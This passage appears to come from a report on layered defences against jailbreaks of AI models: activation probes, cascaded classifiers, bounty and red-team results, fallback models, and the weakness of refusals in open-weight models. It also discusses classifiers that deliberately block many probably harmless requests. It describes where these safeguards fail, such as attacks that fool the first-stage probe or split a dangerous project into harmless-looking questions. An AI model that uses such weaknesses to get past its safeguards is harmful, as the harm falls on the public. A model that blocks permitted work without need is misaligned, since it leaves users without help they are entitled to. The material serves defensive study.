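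A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations and turns it into a probability of harm. The model has to compute these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the researchers' example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many.

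Training the probe is harder than running it, because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may start with an innocent paragraph, and ordinary training would teach the probe to treat that paragraph as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, which smooths out isolated spikes. They then weight the loss at each position t by

exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

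where z_t is the averaged score at that position, and the sum runs over all positions s. If an innocent opening scores −3 and a harmful passage scores 3, the opening gets only 0.25% of the weight. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm.

On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and averaging their scores worked much better than using either alone. The scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. All of them had learned from the same kind of data, so the correlation was probably lower because the probe had access to activations. This supports the idea that a second layer helps more when it uses different information. But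 the attempts were recorded in advance, so nobody had designed them to fool the combination.

The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got more than five of eight answers that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and as universal if it got all eight.

| System | Relative computing cost | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Real requests refused |
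| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is the clearest result. The final system uses less than one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier alone, and Anthropic puts this at about 1% of the compute needed to run the main model. The size of the fall in refusals depends on which system is used for comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% fall, from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported to 0.05%. The fall is only about a third when measured against the researchers' own rebuilt version of the older system, and the two intermediate systems refused less often than the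 final one.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited, because the red-teamers found so few jailbreaks. The number of jailbreaks per attempt fell by almost three-quarters from the oldest system to the newest. But if the two systems were equally vulnerable and their 14 jailbreaks were spread at random across all the attempts, the newest would still have one or none about 15% of the time. The four systems also protected different models, and some of the questions and prizes changed between trials.

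The zeros in the table need similar caution. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with the small classifier, though only with substantial effort and automated tools. Nobody found one for the final system in over 1,700 hours, and its single high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find.

The stronger classifier sees only the exchanges that the probe flags, so an attacker who fools the probe gets past both. This means their miss rates can't be multiplied together like those of the layers in the opening calculation. If the probe misses 2% of attacks and the classifier misses 10% of the attacks the probe flags, 11.8% get through. Only 0.2% would get through if either could block an attack alone and their errors were independent.

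This arrangement reduces false alarms instead, because the system refuses a harmless request only if the probe flags it and the combined score is also high. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore set the probe to flag many exchanges. It sent 5.5% of real traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system refused about one in 110 of those exchanges. The multiplication does apply when this whole system is combined with the model's own refusals, since either can stop an attack.

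### The safeguards around Claude Fable 5

Anthropic lists four kinds of safeguard for Fable 5: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring, which looks for patterns of misuse in past conversations. ITPro reports that, according to the company, a bounty programme before the launch produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. UK AISI jailbroke the same model within hours, though perhaps not universally, which shows how much such results depend on who is searching.

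The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, and this safety margin makes them harder to jailbreak. Suppose a classifier gives a harmful request a score of 0.9 and blocks everything above 0.8. A jailbreak that lowers the score by 0.2 gets through. If the threshold is 0.5, the same jailbreak fails, but the classifier also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

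In cybersecurity, the classifiers should block clearly malicious work, such as writing ransomware, and work that has legitimate uses but could do great harm, such as penetration testing. They should allow ordinary debugging and patching. The margin mostly covers tasks between these, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic usually considers these tasks harmless but blocks a large share of them anyway. It made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and accepted still more false alarms when it repaired the classifier after the June withdrawal.

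Blocked requests usually go to a weaker model, either Claude Opus 4.8 for hacking or the newer Opus 5 for biology and chemistry. This makes false alarms less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. It also limits the damage from an attack on the fallback model, which has its own safeguards and less dangerous knowledge. According to Fortune (2026), early data showed that at most 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier system's 0.05% refusal rate, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects.

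Biologists had the most trouble with the margin, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the August update. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new data. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users can now get help with lab results, symptoms and coursework, but the system still sends most questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.

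This shows that a developer can correct a separate classifier faster than it can retrain a large model. It is harder to tell whether the correction weakened security. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and ambiguous biology requests, but the announcement doesn't include attack success rates before and after the change.

Offline monitoring can catch attacks that the other layers all miss for the same reason. The model and its classifiers follow similar policies, so they may all let through a dangerous project that an attacker has split into acceptable questions. An analyst who looks at the whole series can notice what the questions have in common. The attacker may already have the answers by then, but the developer can still close the account and train the classifiers on the new pattern.

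### Evidence from whole products

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested commercial systems with all the layers of defence their developers had added. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first screened every attack on eight requests per area and ran the full test only on the most successful.

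| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating real costs. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share that would work is probably below 0.3% and could be zero.

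The tests included no attacks that adapt to a model's responses, although Timm and colleagues say that these can be especially effective against the most robust targets. Their automatic judge missed about 24% of the successes that people had identified in a sample. At that rate, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. This error rate is too small to explain the gap between the two pairs of models, but it is another reason not to take the zeros literally. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the results as a lower bound on the models' vulnerability, not as proof that they are secure.

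FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop all known or easily found versions of these 67 techniques, alone or combined, from reliably producing practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard deliberately asks only for defences that other developers already use, so any system that fails it is behind the best current practice. Systems that pass could still be vulnerable to other attacks.

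In FAR.AI's May test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, nearly every attack worked, and preparing one took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. *Security Stress Test* also reports that the model refused every direct request, so a developer who had tested only those would have found no failures. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so developers can't count on a jailbreak weakening the model as a further layer of defence.

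Timm and colleagues attribute the success of the strongest systems to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added several layers to its ChatGPT agent that July. Davies found only a weak link between models' capabilities and their resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation), and also credits engineering rather than greater intelligence.

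This explanation is plausible, but comparing products can't show how much the layers contributed. Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 also differ in their base models, safety training, policies and reasoning, and outsiders don't know exactly which layers each product has outside the model. Changes between versions are just as hard to interpret. Expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while resistance in other areas did not improve. Either a new biology filter or better training on biology requests could explain this.

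To isolate the effect of layering, a tester would have to switch each layer on and off around the same model and let attackers adapt to every combination. Anthropic's comparison of 86% and 4.4% comes closest, since Anthropic added classifiers to an otherwise unchanged model. But it used a fixed set of prompts and didn't test the classifiers around a model without safety training.

### What the extra layers cost

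Layered defences now need about 1% as much computation as the main model, down from about 24%, so computing overhead is a much weaker objection than it once was. They still take a lot of engineering work. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

False alarms are the more lasting problem. If either of two layers can block a request, and each independently refuses 1% of harmless requests, together they refuse almost 2%. Safety training can already make a model refuse harmless requests, and layers outside the model add more refusals.

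Even a classifier with a very low error rate produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in a million comes from a real attacker and the classifier refuses 0.05% of the rest. For every attack it blocks, it also refuses about 500 harmless requests. This may be acceptable if the attack could help someone build a biological weapon, but not if the harm is minor. Developers therefore concentrate these layers on a few very dangerous subjects.

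### Models that anyone can download

Layers outside the model work only while the developer controls how people use it, and the developer loses that control once someone downloads the weights. A company that offers an open-weight model as a service can add its own layers, but these protect only that service. Developers can't recall or repair downloaded copies, so a jailbreak that works on a released version will keep working on those copies indefinitely.

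Trained refusals come with the weights, but they are easy to remove. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), an open DeepSeek model complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning, as did closed models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune at the time. Of the methods covered earlier, filtering dangerous material out of the data before training resisted this kind of tampering best, at least on small models.

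Open models therefore limit how long the defences around a closed model can keep a dangerous ability out of reach. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the most capable models in April 2026. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, even perfect defences would delay access to them by only about eight months. That delay is still useful because it gives defenders time to, for example, find and fix software flaws.

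### What trained resistance still adds

The model's refusals apply to every kind of harmful request, while classifiers cover only the subjects in their constitutions. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and would do little to stop someone from writing a harassing message. Trained refusals are also a backup when an outside layer fails for ordinary technical reasons, as when the output filter let through 128 extra tokens.

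On subjects that classifiers do cover, better training can still reduce the number of successful attacks. In Anthropic's test, 86% of attacks got past the model and the classifiers missed about 5% of those. If training had cut the 86% to 43% and the classifiers had missed the same share, the overall success rate would have fallen from 4.4% to 2.2%.

That gain depends on which attacks the model learns to resist. The overall rate stays at 4.4% if the classifiers already block all of those attacks, but it could fall well below 2.2% if the model learns to resist most of the attacks that the classifiers miss. Developers with several layers therefore have good reason to focus adversarial training on attacks that get past the other layers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest training models to resist requests for disguised answers, one of the main weaknesses they found in the first generation of classifiers.
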